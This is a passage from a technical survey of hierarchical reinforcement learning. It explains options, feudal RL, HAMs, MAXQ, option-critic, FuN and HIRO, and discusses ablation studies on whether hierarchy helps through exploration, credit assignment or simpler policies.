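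The failure occurs because the segments leave out the first action and the states in the middle do not show which action the agent took. If segments started at every step and each state recorded the choice, bootstrapping could connect the choice to the reward, even though no ten-step segment contains both. The agent would learn from later segments that the states after L lead to a reward, and from the first segment that L leads to those states. One-step TD learning works the same way with even shorter segments.

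Options avoid this failure if the state in which each option stops includes everything that affects later rewards, because the term γᵏv(s′) then carries that information back to the earlier choice. The example therefore does not show that all short-horizon methods lose information. But if a designer reduces the controller's state in the corridor to the agent's position, the controller can no longer use the next state's value to learn that picking up the key was worthwhile.

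## Programs with callable subroutines

An agent with options usually has two levels of behaviour, the controller and the options, but long tasks may need many more. In a keynote talk, Russell (2012) estimated that a trip to a conference takes about three billion elementary actions. If behaviours can call other behaviours, and each makes ten calls before it ends, ten levels of nesting cover the whole trip, and no behaviour has to look more than ten decisions ahead.

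In the 1990s, researchers built systems that treat behaviour as a program whose subroutines call one another. These systems differ in how much of the program the designer writes and in which rewards each subroutine learns from. The choice of rewards determines how far information about a late reward must be passed back.

### Call-and-return execution

A program with subroutines keeps a stack, a list of the subroutines that have started but not ended. A call adds a subroutine to the list. When that subroutine ends, the program removes it and the caller continues. In the corridor, the main task might call "open the door", which calls "walk to the door". That subroutine then chooses the elementary action of stepping right. The main task and "open the door" wait until "walk to the door" ends.

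Every subroutine has a stopping rule that specifies the states in which it ends. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a procedure in which the agent checks the rules of all active subroutines after each elementary action. If someone else opens the door while the agent is walking to it, "open the door" ends, which also ends "walk to the door", and control returns to the main task.

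The agent's next action depends on the call stack as well as the state. In the same cell of a corridor, it may step right during one subroutine and left during another. A complete value function would need an entry for every combination of state and stack. Designers can accept the larger table or let each subroutine learn without regard to its caller, which saves memory but can make the overall policy worse.

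### Feudal reinforcement learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) arranges an agent's decisions as a hierarchy of managers and workers. It divides a maze into quarters, then repeatedly divides each quarter into smaller quarters, down to single cells. A manager can command the level below to move to the next region north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current region. The level below receives this command as part of its state and chooses a more detailed command for the next level down. The lowest level moves the agent one cell. Control returns to a manager when the agent enters a new region at that manager's level of detail.

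Dayan and Hinton call their main principle "reward hiding". A worker earns a reward for carrying out its command, even a mistaken one, and nothing for disobeying, even if disobeying gets the agent to the goal. Workers can therefore learn to cross a region before the agent has ever found the goal, and the delay before the final reward does not affect their learning.

Managers learn only from commands that the levels below carried out. If a manager commands a move east and the agent goes north instead, the manager's estimate for "east" does not change. Managers receive only the agent's approximate position, and workers have no access to their manager's own goal.

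In a 32 × 32 maze, the feudal system at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, because many steps did not carry out the managers' commands. Later it learned much faster. When the goal moved, the system was slow to stop searching the old location, but it then explored efficiently because the workers already knew how to get around. Across mazes of different sizes, its advantage appeared after fewer iterations as the task became more complex. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either method, so the comparison is only approximate.

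The system depends on a sensible division of the task. Workers have to learn every command their manager might give, including useless ones. A manager's simplified view can leave out something that determines what happens next, such as the key in the corridor. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that this can make a problem insoluble. Dietterich adds that the algorithm does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. Later deep feudal networks learn their own goals instead of using a fixed grid.

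### Programs with some choices left open

A designer often knows roughly how to do a task but not the best choice at every point. *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1998) lets the designer write the known part as a program and leave the rest to learning. These programs, called Hierarchical Abstract Machines (HAMs), consist of small machines with four kinds of state. An action state performs an elementary action, a call state starts another machine, a stop state returns control to the caller, and a choice state leaves the next step to be learned.

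The test problem was a maze of hallways and obstacles with about 3,600 states and a discount factor of γ = 0.999. The top machine chooses a direction at each intersection and calls a machine that follows the hallway. When the agent meets an obstacle, the hallway machine chooses between backing away and following the wall, then calls a third machine to carry out the choice.

Parr and Russell proved that the agent needs to learn values only at choice points. Between them, the program determines every action, so the problem becomes a semi-Markov decision process, as it does with options. Their algorithm, HAMQ-learning, adds up the discounted reward R over the k steps from one choice point c to the next, c′, and then updates

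Q(c, a) ← Q(c, a) + α[R + γᵏV(c′) − Q(c, a)]

where a is the choice the agent made at c, and V(c′) is the highest value of any choice at c′. Each choice point combines a state of the environment with a position in the program. The algorithm converges to the best policy that the program allows.

HAMQ-learning took 270,000 iterations to reach a level that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9 million. When the agent had a model of the maze and could plan, finding a good policy with the program took 185 seconds, plus 866 seconds to combine the program with the model. Finding the optimal policy without the program took 4,544 seconds. Parr and Russell acknowledge that the speed-up reflects the knowledge in the program. The ordinary learner had to discover how to get around obstacles, whereas the program already contained four strategies for doing so.

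HAMs are laborious to write, because a designer needs separate machines for walking north, south, east and west. Andre and Russell (2000), in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added parameters, so that one machine can handle walking in any direction, as well as memory variables and interrupts. Their example is a robot that delivers mail, patrols a building, recharges its battery and cleans its camera lens. In the extended language, its program needs 9 machines instead of 63. The agent has to learn 15,800 values, compared with 307,200 for ordinary Q-learning. The extensions mainly help the programmer, since an equivalent HAM would reduce the learning problem just as much.

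Andre and Russell then built these features into the programming language Lisp to create ALisp, which also allows recursion. An ALisp subroutine can call itself, as some recent language models do, whereas a machine in a HAM may not, even indirectly.

### The MAXQ decomposition

Dietterich's method, MAXQ, divides the value function the same way the program is divided into subroutines. His example is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid with four marked squares, R, G, B and Y. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to one of the four. The reward is −1 for every action, 20 for a successful delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or set down the passenger in the wrong place. There is no discounting.

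The designer divides the task into subroutines. Root, the whole task, calls Get and Put. Get calls Navigate(t), which drives to a marked square t, and then picks up the passenger. Put calls Navigate(t) for the destination and then sets the passenger down. When a parent subroutine in state s calls a, the value of that call is

Q(parent, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(parent, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while a runs. C(parent, s, a), the completion function, is the reward it expects from the moment a ends until the parent ends. With discounting, C also includes the factor γᵏ for the k steps that a takes.

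If a is an elementary action, V(a, s) is its expected immediate reward. If a is a subroutine, V(a, s) is the value of the call that a itself makes in s, so the same formula splits it again. The value of the whole task is therefore the reward for the next elementary action plus one completion value for each active subroutine.

Suppose the passenger is at R and wants to go to B, and the taxi is one square south of R. The best plan is to drive one square, pick up the passenger, drive seven squares and set the passenger down. These ten actions give a total reward of −10 and the delivery adds 20, so the value is 10. Dietterich calculates the first row of the table, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

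| Moment | Next elementary action and its reward | C in Navigate | C in Get or Put | C in Root | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One square south of R | Move north, −1 | 0 | −1 (Get) | 12 | 10 |
| At R, passenger waiting | Pick up, −1 | not active | 0 (Get) | 12 | 11 |
| At R, passenger on board | Move towards B, −1 | −6 | 19 (Put) | 0 | 12 |
| At B, passenger on board | Set down, 19 | not active | 0 (Put) | 0 | 19 |

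In the first row, the move north has a reward of −1 and completes Navigate, so nothing remains at that level. Get still requires a pick-up, which has a reward of −1. Root still requires the delivery, whose rewards of −8 and 20 sum to 12. In the third row, Navigate requires six more moves after the next one, and Put then receives a reward of 19 for setting the passenger down.

The division limits which values a mistake changes. If the taxi makes a two-square detour on the way to R, the value of Navigate(R) falls by 2, but the completion values in Get and Root remain −1 and 12. If the detour is on the way to B instead, the completion value in Root falls from 12 to 10, and the estimates for fetching the passenger stay the same. Navigate's values don't include the delivery reward because they only count rewards up to the marked square.

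To learn these values, the agent records the reward of each elementary action. When a subroutine ends in state s′ after k steps, the agent moves the completion value of the subroutine's parent towards γᵏV(parent, s′). Once the agent has a good estimate of Put's value, this update carries the delivery reward directly back to the decision to call Get, however long the drive to the passenger was. Inside Navigate, information still passes back one move at a time, so a 500-square drive would involve the same long chain of estimates as the corridor unless the designer divided it further.

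The agent can learn at all levels at the same time, and Dietterich proved that this learning converges as long as the agent keeps exploring and gradually comes to favour the best choices. The designer can give a subroutine an artificial reward for ending in a desirable state. The agent uses this reward only to choose actions within the subroutine and keeps a separate set of completion values that exclude it, so the reward does not distort the parent's estimates.

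### Ignoring irrelevant variables

Splitting the value function takes more memory if every subroutine stores separate values for every state. The taxi task has 500 states: 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger locations (including inside the taxi) and 4 destinations. Ordinary Q-learning stores a value for each of the six actions in each state, or 3,000 values. MAXQ needs 14,000, but only 632 if each subroutine leaves out the variables irrelevant to it.

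| Stored values | Using the full state | Ignoring irrelevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of elementary actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Completion values in Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Completion values in Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values in Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values in Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Navigate needs only the taxi's position and its target, because the best route is the same with or without a passenger. With 4 moves, 25 positions and 4 targets, it has 400 values. Root needs fewer, because the taxi is always at the passenger's square when Get ends. The value of completing the task from there depends only on the 16 combinations of the passenger's starting point and destination.

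Discounting removes part of this saving. If the taxi starts further away, Get takes longer and the later delivery reward is discounted more, so Root's values must now depend on the taxi's position. The same applies to Get's and Put's values for what follows Navigate. By the same count, a discounted version would need 1,208 values.

Dietterich tested MAXQ on a harder version of the taxi task. The taxi slips sideways on 20% of its moves, and the passenger has a 30% chance of changing destination just after the taxi sets off with them. He tuned each method separately and averaged 100 runs. With irrelevant variables left out of the state, MAXQ reached the best performance its program allowed after about 40,000 steps, and ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach the same level. With the full state, MAXQ converged more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, so the subroutines alone did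 not speed up learning overall. They did improve early performance by ruling out pointless actions, such as trying to set down a passenger during a drive.

Ordinary Q-learning eventually overtook both versions, because when the passenger changed destination, the hierarchical agent still drove to the old one first. Dietterich fixed this by gradually letting the agent choose again from the top of the program after every step, instead of only when a subroutine ended. The agent then reached optimal performance with little or no additional exploration.

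Some rewards do not fit the division. Suppose the taxi has limited fuel and incurs a penalty of 20 if it runs out. Navigate's route should not depend on fuel, but if its state leaves fuel out, the same move from the same square sometimes incurs the penalty and sometimes doesn't, so Navigate can't learn consistent values. Adding fuel to the state would avoid this but enlarge every table. Dietterich calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem. In his solution, the designer assigns the penalty to Root, which decides when to refuel. He left open how an algorithm could make this assignment itself.

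### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward that the program allows. It is recursively optimal if every subroutine is optimal for its own task, given the behaviour of the subroutines it calls. HAMQ-learning converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, whereas MAXQ guarantees only a recursively optimal one, which can earn much less reward.

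In Dietterich's example, a robot must leave a room and reach a goal in the next one, with a reward of -1 for each move. The room has an upper exit, which is 2 moves from the goal, and a lower exit, which is 6 moves from it. One subroutine leaves the room and another walks to the goal. Suppose the robot is 2 moves from the lower exit and 4 from the upper.

| Exit | Cost of leaving the room | Cost of reaching the goal | Total cost |
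|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The subroutine for leaving the room takes the lower exit because it is the shortest way out. The other subroutine then takes the shortest path to the goal. Each is optimal for its own task, but the robot makes two unnecessary moves. Further learning does not help, because the first subroutine's values never include the length of the path from the exit to the goal.

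If the designer gives the first subroutine an artificial reward of −2 at the upper exit and −6 at the lower one, the robot makes the right choice. But the designer has to know the value of each exit in advance, and poorly chosen artificial rewards can make the result arbitrarily bad. An algorithm that Dean and Lin published in 1995 starts with guesses of these values and corrects them, but it has to solve the hierarchical problem repeatedly, which may take as long as solving the original problem without subroutines.

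The designer can also pass the missing information to the subroutine as a parameter, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out. Here, the parent could specify which exit to use. However, each possible parameter value adds another task to learn and another choice for the parent.

Dietterich accepted the weaker guarantee because a subroutine that ignores its caller is easier to reuse and needs fewer variables. For example, Navigate can serve both Get and Put with 400 values only because it ignores what happens after it ends. Andre and Russell (2002) later showed in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* that ALisp programs can ignore many irrelevant variables and still be hierarchically optimal. On two variants of the taxi task, their agents learned better policies faster and transferred skills from one problem to another.

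Hierarchical optimality can also produce subroutines that do not do what the designer intended. In the mail-delivery task, Andre and Russell's program sent the robot on patrol whenever there was no mail. Waiting in the mail room earned more reward because it avoided delivery delays, so the agent learned a navigation subroutine that stayed there instead of going to the specified destination. When they changed the program to prevent this, navigation worked as intended but the overall policy was suboptimal. A feudal worker would not have learned to wait, since it earns reward only for reaching the place its manager specifies.

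### Calling behaviours learned for earlier goals

In HAMs and MAXQ, the designer decides which subroutines exist and which can call which. An agent can instead build up behaviours as it learns. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) uses reward machines, small state machines that describe the events needed to complete a task. Its machines can call one another, and the agent explores harder tasks using the machines it has already learned.

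A recent agent reuses its own policy more directly. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) trained one network on 256 goals in Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The network receives a description of the current goal. In one version, the network can either take an elementary action or call any goal it already achieves in at least a third of its attempts. While pursuing "place a furnace", for example, the agent might call "have at least 8 stone".

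After a call, the network acts for 32 steps as if the called goal were its own, and then returns to the original goal. There is no stack, so a call made during another call replaces the called goal without extending the time limit, and the network returns directly to the original goal when the limit is reached. Reaching the called goal does not end the call early. Calls shorten the sequence of decisions only by a fixed factor. Each takes 33 steps, including the step used to make the call, so filling an episode of the maximum length, 4,096 steps, would still require about 124 calls.

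The agent's only reward is 1 for achieving the goal assigned to the episode. A value network learns from every step, including those within calls, but the policy update covers only the decisions made outside calls. If calling "have at least 8 stone" helps the agent place a furnace, the agent becomes more likely to make that call, but the actions within the call receive no direct credit. The agent learns those actions mainly in episodes where collecting stone is the assigned goal.

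This differs from the feudal system, in which workers earn rewards for obeying during the task itself. It avoids reinforcing a poor sequence of actions just because the larger task happened to succeed, but it also prevents a called behaviour from directly learning to suit its caller, as with the subroutine that always took the nearest exit. The separation is incomplete because all goals share one network, so an update for one goal can change the behaviour for another.

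The agent that could call subroutines averaged a 31.3% success rate across the 256 goals when a language model helped choose which goals to practise, compared with 25.5% when the choice was based only on recent learning progress. Both versions could make calls, so the difference measures only the benefit of choosing better training goals.

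## Experiments with learned hierarchies and what explains their gains

In most of the systems above, a designer decided what each subroutine was for. Since about 2016, researchers have also trained neural networks that learn the controller and the lower-level behaviours together. Some of these agents solved tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. But a hierarchical agent explores differently, passes rewards back over longer steps and often gives its lower level extra rewards, so a simple comparison with a flat agent cannot show which of these differences explain the gains.

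Several studies have removed these differences one at a time. They attribute most of the gain to better exploration and the extra rewards when the agent collects its own data. Hierarchy also makes learning itself easier in some experiments, mainly when the flat agent relies on short learning targets or has to imitate very complex behaviour.

### Options learned from the task reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how to train an option's policy and stopping rule from the task reward alone. The designer chooses only the number of options. Each option's policy learns much as a flat policy would, by making actions more likely if they lead to higher returns.

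The stopping rule needs a different calculation. Suppose the agent arrives in state s′ while following option o, which stops there with probability β. The expected return is

(1−β)q(s′, o) + βv(s′)

where q(s′, o) is the value of continuing with the option and v(s′) is the value of letting the controller choose again. Training lowers β if continuing is worth more than choosing again, and raises it if continuing is worth less.

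Training tends to make options shorter and shorter. If the controller always picks the best option, choosing again is worth at least as much as continuing. If continuing is worth 0.600 and the best alternative appears to be worth 0.605, training makes the option more likely to stop, even if the difference is only an estimation error. Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding a margin of 0.01 to the value of continuing. In this example, the margin raises that value to 0.610, so the agent continues with the current option.

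*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes such a margin as a deliberation cost, the amount by which a new option must beat the current one. Without it, maximizing return doesn't favor long options, because a policy over elementary actions can already be optimal. Training can also fail in the opposite way, with one option learning the whole task and never stopping, and in both cases the agent has no hierarchy in practice.

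In the four-room grid, option-critic learned to reach a doorway about as quickly as flat methods did. When the researchers moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, option-critic adapted faster on average than two flat agents over 350 runs. The options usually stopped near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful. In Atari, an agent with eight options scored higher than the original DQN in three of four games. But DQN was already a weak baseline by then, and the experiments do not show whether the advantage came from passing credit over longer periods.

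### Goals for the lower level

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) revived Dayan and Hinton's managers and workers in an architecture called FuN. The manager learns an internal representation of the game and sets directions in it, each describing how the representation should change over the next ten steps. The worker chooses the elementary actions and earns an extra reward when the change matches the direction.

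The manager learns from the game's reward alone. Training moves its goal towards the direction in which the representation changed if the return is higher than predicted, and away from that direction if the return is lower. This update does not use the worker's individual actions. Unlike Dayan and Hinton's workers, FuN's worker also receives the game's own reward, and it performed worse without that reward.

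In Montezuma's Revenge, FuN completed the first room in fewer than 200 million steps, while a flat recurrent network needed more than 300 million. FuN later scored up to 2,600 points. But its manager used γ = 0.999 and the flat agent used 0.99, so the two agents differed in discount factor as well as hierarchy.

Vezhnevets and colleagues compared FuN with the flat agent on ten other Atari games, trying discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 for both FuN's manager and the flat agent. FuN did clearly better in five games, the flat agent did better in three, and the two were about equal in the others. In Frostbite, FuN scored seven times as much as the other agents, but its manager used γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of only 20 steps, so a long-sighted manager does not explain that gain. Shortening the manager's goals from ten steps to one also hurt performance less than most of the other changes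 they tried.

FuN also trained its memory on sequences of 400 steps, compared with 40 or 100 for the flat agent. Longer sequences made the flat agent perform worse, so using 400 steps for both would not have made the comparison fair.

HIRO, the system in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018), uses a simpler kind of goal. Every ten steps, the higher-level controller sets a desired change in the robot's position and the positions of its limbs. The lower level's reward at each step is the negative of the distance to that target, so the lower level can start learning to move before the robot has ever completed the task.

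HIRO reuses old experience so that it needs less new data, but old experience can mislead the higher-level controller. Suppose that early in training this controller asked the robot to move five metres east, but the robot stumbled and moved only one. The record pairs a request for five metres with a movement of one, which is no longer what happens once the lower level has learned to walk properly.

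HIRO therefore replaces the recorded goal with one that would make the current lower level behave as the old one did. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change that occurred and eight random variations on that change. It keeps the candidate that makes the current lower level most likely to take the recorded actions. In the example, the new goal might be to move one metre.

The main tests of HIRO used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In the first task, the ant has to walk around a U-shaped corridor. In the second, it has to push a block out of its way, and in the third, it has to push a block into a gap so that it can cross. After ten million steps, HIRO's best policies succeeded in 99% of attempts at the first task, 92% at the second and 66% at the third, averaged over ten runs. A flat agent made almost no progress, and a version of HIRO that incorporated FuN's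 main ideas never succeeded.

Relabelling mattered mainly in the two block tasks. Training the lower level first and then freezing it also keeps old records valid, but this made performance worse in the harder tasks, where the robot has to learn new movements as it reaches new places. This approach worked better than relabelling in the simpler task of collecting apples while avoiding bombs.

### Flat agents with the same experience

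Comparisons of complete systems are still common. For example, Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues (2026) report in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that a two-level agent outperformed a flat one in search-and-rescue tasks. To find out where such an advantage comes from, researchers have to give a flat agent some of the benefits of hierarchy without the hierarchy.

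Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested HIRO on four ant tasks. They trained each agent for ten million steps and averaged the results of five runs. In the standard version, the controller's goals last ten steps, both when it collects experience and when it learns from it. The researchers varied these two durations separately.

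Learning from transitions of more than one step was crucial in two tasks, but lengthening them further brought no consistent benefit. Keeping each goal for longer during exploration helped in three of the four tasks. Even with a new goal at every step, HIRO often made noticeable progress where a flat agent had made almost none, so goal duration could explain only part of its advantage.

They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, with 30% of its training data drawn from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own. With 3-step returns, the shadow agent performed about as well as HIRO in three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. A flat agent that used multi-step returns but trained only on its own experience still failed. So once HIRO had found useful behaviour, a flat policy could learn from it almost as well as a hierarchical one.

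The last experiments tested two ways to improve the flat agent's exploration. Explore & Exploit trains one flat policy to earn the task reward and another to reach random positions. Every few steps, it chooses the first with 80% probability and the second with 20%. Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies on the task reward and switches between them at random. Neither method has a controller that learns which policy to use. Each matched HIRO in three of the four tasks, though not the same three.

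In the corridor, persistence makes exploration about ten times faster, even though the agent learns nothing about long-term value. If the agent keeps going in each randomly chosen direction for ten steps, it has to cross only 50 blocks instead of 500 cells. This takes about 2,500 choices, or 25,000 moves, compared with 250,000 moves if it chose a new direction at every step.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy comes from better exploration. The training benefit came from multi-step returns, which a flat agent can use too. They found no clear advantage in learning values for goals instead of joint movements. Using separate networks for separate policies did help, but it helped flat methods too.

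The tasks somewhat favour this conclusion. In HIRO's navigation tasks, the ant earns rewards for approaching the target, so it gets feedback before the end. The tasks are difficult because the direct route is sometimes wrong, as when the ant pushes a block into its own path. This makes exploration hard, but only weakly tests credit assignment over long delays. The researchers also fixed the goals as horizontal positions, which suit these tasks well, and did not test whether learned behaviours transfer to new tasks.

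### Credit assignment in small grids

De Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022), in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, instead tried to remove every benefit of hierarchy except credit assignment. Their agents moved through small grids and mazes, where moves always succeeded, and received a reward only at the goal. The agents stored values in tables, so they could not generalise between similar states.

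In their hierarchical agents, each upper level can choose any state as a subgoal, and the level below has a limited number of steps to reach it. After every move, the agent treats the state it just reached as if an upper level had chosen it as a subgoal. If an upper level can set subgoals up to ten steps away, an agent that reaches the goal can immediately update the value of "head for the goal" in each of the last ten states, whatever route it took.

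The flat agents used standard multi-step methods to search for the best policy. When an agent explores by making a move it doesn't consider best, these methods stop passing later rewards back beyond that move, because the rewards no longer reflect its best policy. The agents chose one of four moves at random 25% of the time. If one move in each state looks best, about 81% of the moves made are that move, and only 19% of eight-move sequences contain no deviation. An upper level can pass the reward back over the deviations in a single step.

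The researchers compared agents with one to four levels, using 200 runs for each setting. Agents with more levels generally found shorter routes to the goal. To test whether this was only because rewards travelled further back, the researchers adjusted the discount factors and return lengths so that every agent passed credit back equally far. They also trained some hierarchical agents entirely on moves chosen by their lowest level, which removed the effect of hierarchical exploration. The hierarchical agents still did better than the flat one.

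Hierarchical exploration was often harmful at first. The table shows the average length of the first training episode for agents using 3-step returns. The episode ended when the agent first found the goal.

| Levels | 20 × 20 grid | 10 × 10 maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 3,064 steps | 2,493 steps |
| 2 | 5,176 steps | 5,000 steps |
| 3 | 8,010 steps | 2,573 steps |
| 4 | 6,563 steps | 1,681 steps |

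The lower levels quickly learned to reach any state that the top level chose. But before the first reward, the top level chose at random, so the agent became skilled at reaching useless states. Hierarchy therefore does not always improve exploration.

Hierarchical agents also gain only a limited advantage from credit assignment. Flat agents that passed rewards back without decay performed nearly as well, especially in the smaller environments. Passing rewards back this way would probably be harder in a noisy task, where long returns vary more.

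The experiment also may not fully isolate credit assignment. A hierarchical agent learns to reach every state, not just the final goal, and can combine routes it discovered in different episodes. De Vries and colleagues call this a "stitching effect" and say it is unclear whether anyone could measure it separately. The method is also impractical at scale. In a grid of 400 states, each upper level needs 64 million values, one for every combination of current state, subgoal and final goal.

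### A billion recorded steps

Exploration plays no role when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Park and colleagues, whose combination lock experiment showed errors accumulating along chains of value estimates, also tested such agents on four simulated robotics tasks. In one, a robot arm has to rearrange eight cubes. In two others, it has to solve versions of the puzzle "Lights Out", in which pressing a button also changes its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. In each task, the agent has to reach a given goal state in as few steps as possible.

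Scripts generated up to one billion steps of data for each task, about 1,000 times as much as standard data sets contain. The robots moved to random places, pressed random buttons or moved random cubes, without trying to complete the test tasks. The researchers also made the problem easier in other ways, such as giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and excluding goals that would require behaviour unlike anything in the data.

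Four standard flat methods were trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps, with four runs per setting. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Performance often levelled off well below 100% as the data grew. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts, so the scripts did produce useful behaviour.

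Larger networks did not solve the problem either. The researchers spent eight days training a network with 591 million parameters, about 35 times the original size. It did better on some tasks but still could not master them, particularly the one with eight cubes.

They then shortened the problem in two ways. The first was to change the value function by replacing one-step targets with n-step returns in a standard method called SAC+BC, keeping the networks and training objective otherwise the same. This greatly improved results on many of the tasks, as it had in the combination lock.

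The other change was to the policy. A flat policy must predict the next movement directly from the current state and a distant goal. With eight cubes, the right movement depends on where every cube is and where it should end up. A two-level policy first predicts a nearby subgoal, such as a state in which the robot has moved one cube, and then predicts a movement towards it. Each of these predictions can be much simpler than the flat policy's.

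To test this, Park and colleagues compared a flat policy and a two-level policy, both trained to imitate the recordings. The two-level policy did much better, but on different tasks from those that n-step returns helped. On some tasks, including the one with eight cubes, it was hard to succeed even occasionally without a two-level policy.

The improvement in imitation must come from dividing a complex prediction into easier ones. Exploration cannot explain it because the data were fixed, and credit assignment cannot explain it because the imitation policies did not learn from rewards. In an agent that learns both values and policies, researchers could easily mistake this benefit for better credit assignment.

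SHARSA combines both changes. Its upper policy learns by imitation to predict the state n steps ahead in the recorded data, given the current state and the final goal. When the agent acts, this policy proposes several of these states as subgoals, and SHARSA uses a value network to choose the most promising one. A lower policy, also trained by imitation, then chooses actions to reach that subgoal. The value network learns from n-step returns over the recorded steps that led to each subgoal. An extension, double SHARSA, also compares several candidate actions at the lower level.

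Only SHARSA and its extended version achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks. This result supports shortening both the value function's horizon and the policy's, but SHARSA also differs from some of its competitors in how it learns values and represents policies. The separate tests of n-step returns and two-level imitation are therefore clearer evidence for shortening each horizon.

No method mastered all four tasks, even with a billion steps, and more data did not always improve SHARSA. Learning from recorded n-step segments works best if the behaviour within each segment is nearly optimal. This condition was plausible here because the scripts moved cubes and pressed buttons competently, but an untrained agent's early experience would be much less useful.

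### Rewards for the lower level

HIRO and FuN reward the lower level for following goals, while option-critic uses only the task reward. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) tested how much this difference matters. In its method, SOL, each option has its own reward function, which can come from the designer or a learned model. The controller learns from the task reward and chooses an option and how many steps it should last, from 1 to 128.

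On difficult credit assignment tasks, flat agents got stuck with poor strategies even when they received the additional rewards. A hierarchical agent trained only on the task reward did no better. Combining the hierarchy with the additional rewards worked best, so neither was enough alone. This fits the earlier results with option-critic, whose options tended to disappear because the task reward did not favor keeping them.

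*Select-to-Act* (2026) also suggests that the gains come from the lower level. Its controller chooses instructions in ordinary language, and the agent's rewards come from a learned model. Replacing the controller's learned reward with the game's own reward barely changed the win rate, but removing the learned reward from both levels lowered it sharply. The lower level therefore seems to have depended on the learned reward much more than the controller did.

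More detailed subgoals are not necessarily better. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, used a language model to propose subgoals for a small grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal behind it. The agent learned faster and earned higher returns with three subgoals, one for each step, than with five, which also included walking to the key and to the door.

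Their system also learned faster than RUDDER and an agent that received only the final reward. They attribute this to better credit assignment, but a reward for progress towards the key also guides the agent there, so it may have helped the agent find the goal in the first place. The comparison with RUDDER does not separate these effects.

### The discount sweep in NetHack

Matthews and colleagues tested Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces (HBS), an extension of SOL, on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game in which successful human runs last between 10,000 and 100,000 turns. SOL's controller chooses one reward function at a time, whereas HBS's controller sets a weight for each and the lower level maximises the weighted sum.

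The agent had five rewards. The main one was for revealing new parts of the dungeon, and the other four were for returning to a higher level of the dungeon, improving its armour, eating and gaining experience. HBS chose each reward's weight from three values, which gives 243 combinations, compared with five options in SOL.

HBS learned more slowly than the other agents at first. It overtook them after about 5 billion steps and was still ahead after 40 billion, averaged over five runs. The researchers then varied the discount factors in runs of 8 billion steps to test whether HBS was better at learning from distant rewards.

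The flat agent, trained with PPO, improved steadily as γ rose to 0.9995, which gives an effective horizon of 2,000 steps. Rewards far in the future therefore matter in NetHack, at least for a flat agent. At higher values of γ, the agent's performance collapsed, probably because the returns became too noisy.

The HBS experiments kept the lower level's discount factor at 0.999 and varied only the controller's, which had little effect on performance. Both factors apply per game step, so they are directly comparable. Even with the controller's γ close to 0.99, HBS outperformed PPO at its best setting. At that value the controller's effective horizon is about 100 steps, shorter than its longest option. The controller therefore did not need an effective horizon of thousands of steps to be useful.

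Matthews and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from exploration. In NetHack, an agent sometimes has to go back up to make progress, because side branches start on particular levels. The basic PPO agent mostly kept descending and entered one branch, the Gnomish Mines, in fewer than half of its games. HBS regularly visited both the Mines and the main dungeon's deeper levels. It also found a third branch, Sokoban, about twice as often as the next best agent. Adding more reward functions generally improved HBS but made SOL worse, which suggests that the ability to mix rewards was important.

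Part of this advantage came from the rewards themselves. A PPO agent with a fixed bonus for going up entered the Mines far more often than the basic version. But a fixed bonus applies throughout the game, while HBS can change the weights to suit the situation. Testing even three values for each of the four additional bonuses in PPO would require 81 combinations, and a single run often took more than 10 billion steps.

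The discount sweep is weaker evidence about credit assignment as a whole. The lower level always had an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, and it learned as if its current mixture of rewards, which included the main task reward, would stay the same for the rest of the game. A short-sighted controller could therefore still benefit from a lower level that had learned to act for the long term. Varying the lower level's discount factor as well would show how much HBS depends on the lower level's long horizon.

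### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The agents in these studies had different kinds of experience and different help in choosing subgoals, so the studies could not all have found the same benefits.

| Study | Source of experience | Subgoals or rewards for the lower level | Main benefit reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues | The agents' own exploration | Positions, chosen as the goal type by the researchers | Exploration |
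| De Vries and colleagues | The agents' own exploration, with or without the upper levels | Any state in the grid | Credit assignment |
| Park and colleagues | Fixed recordings | Later states in the recordings | Shorter chains of estimates and simpler policies |
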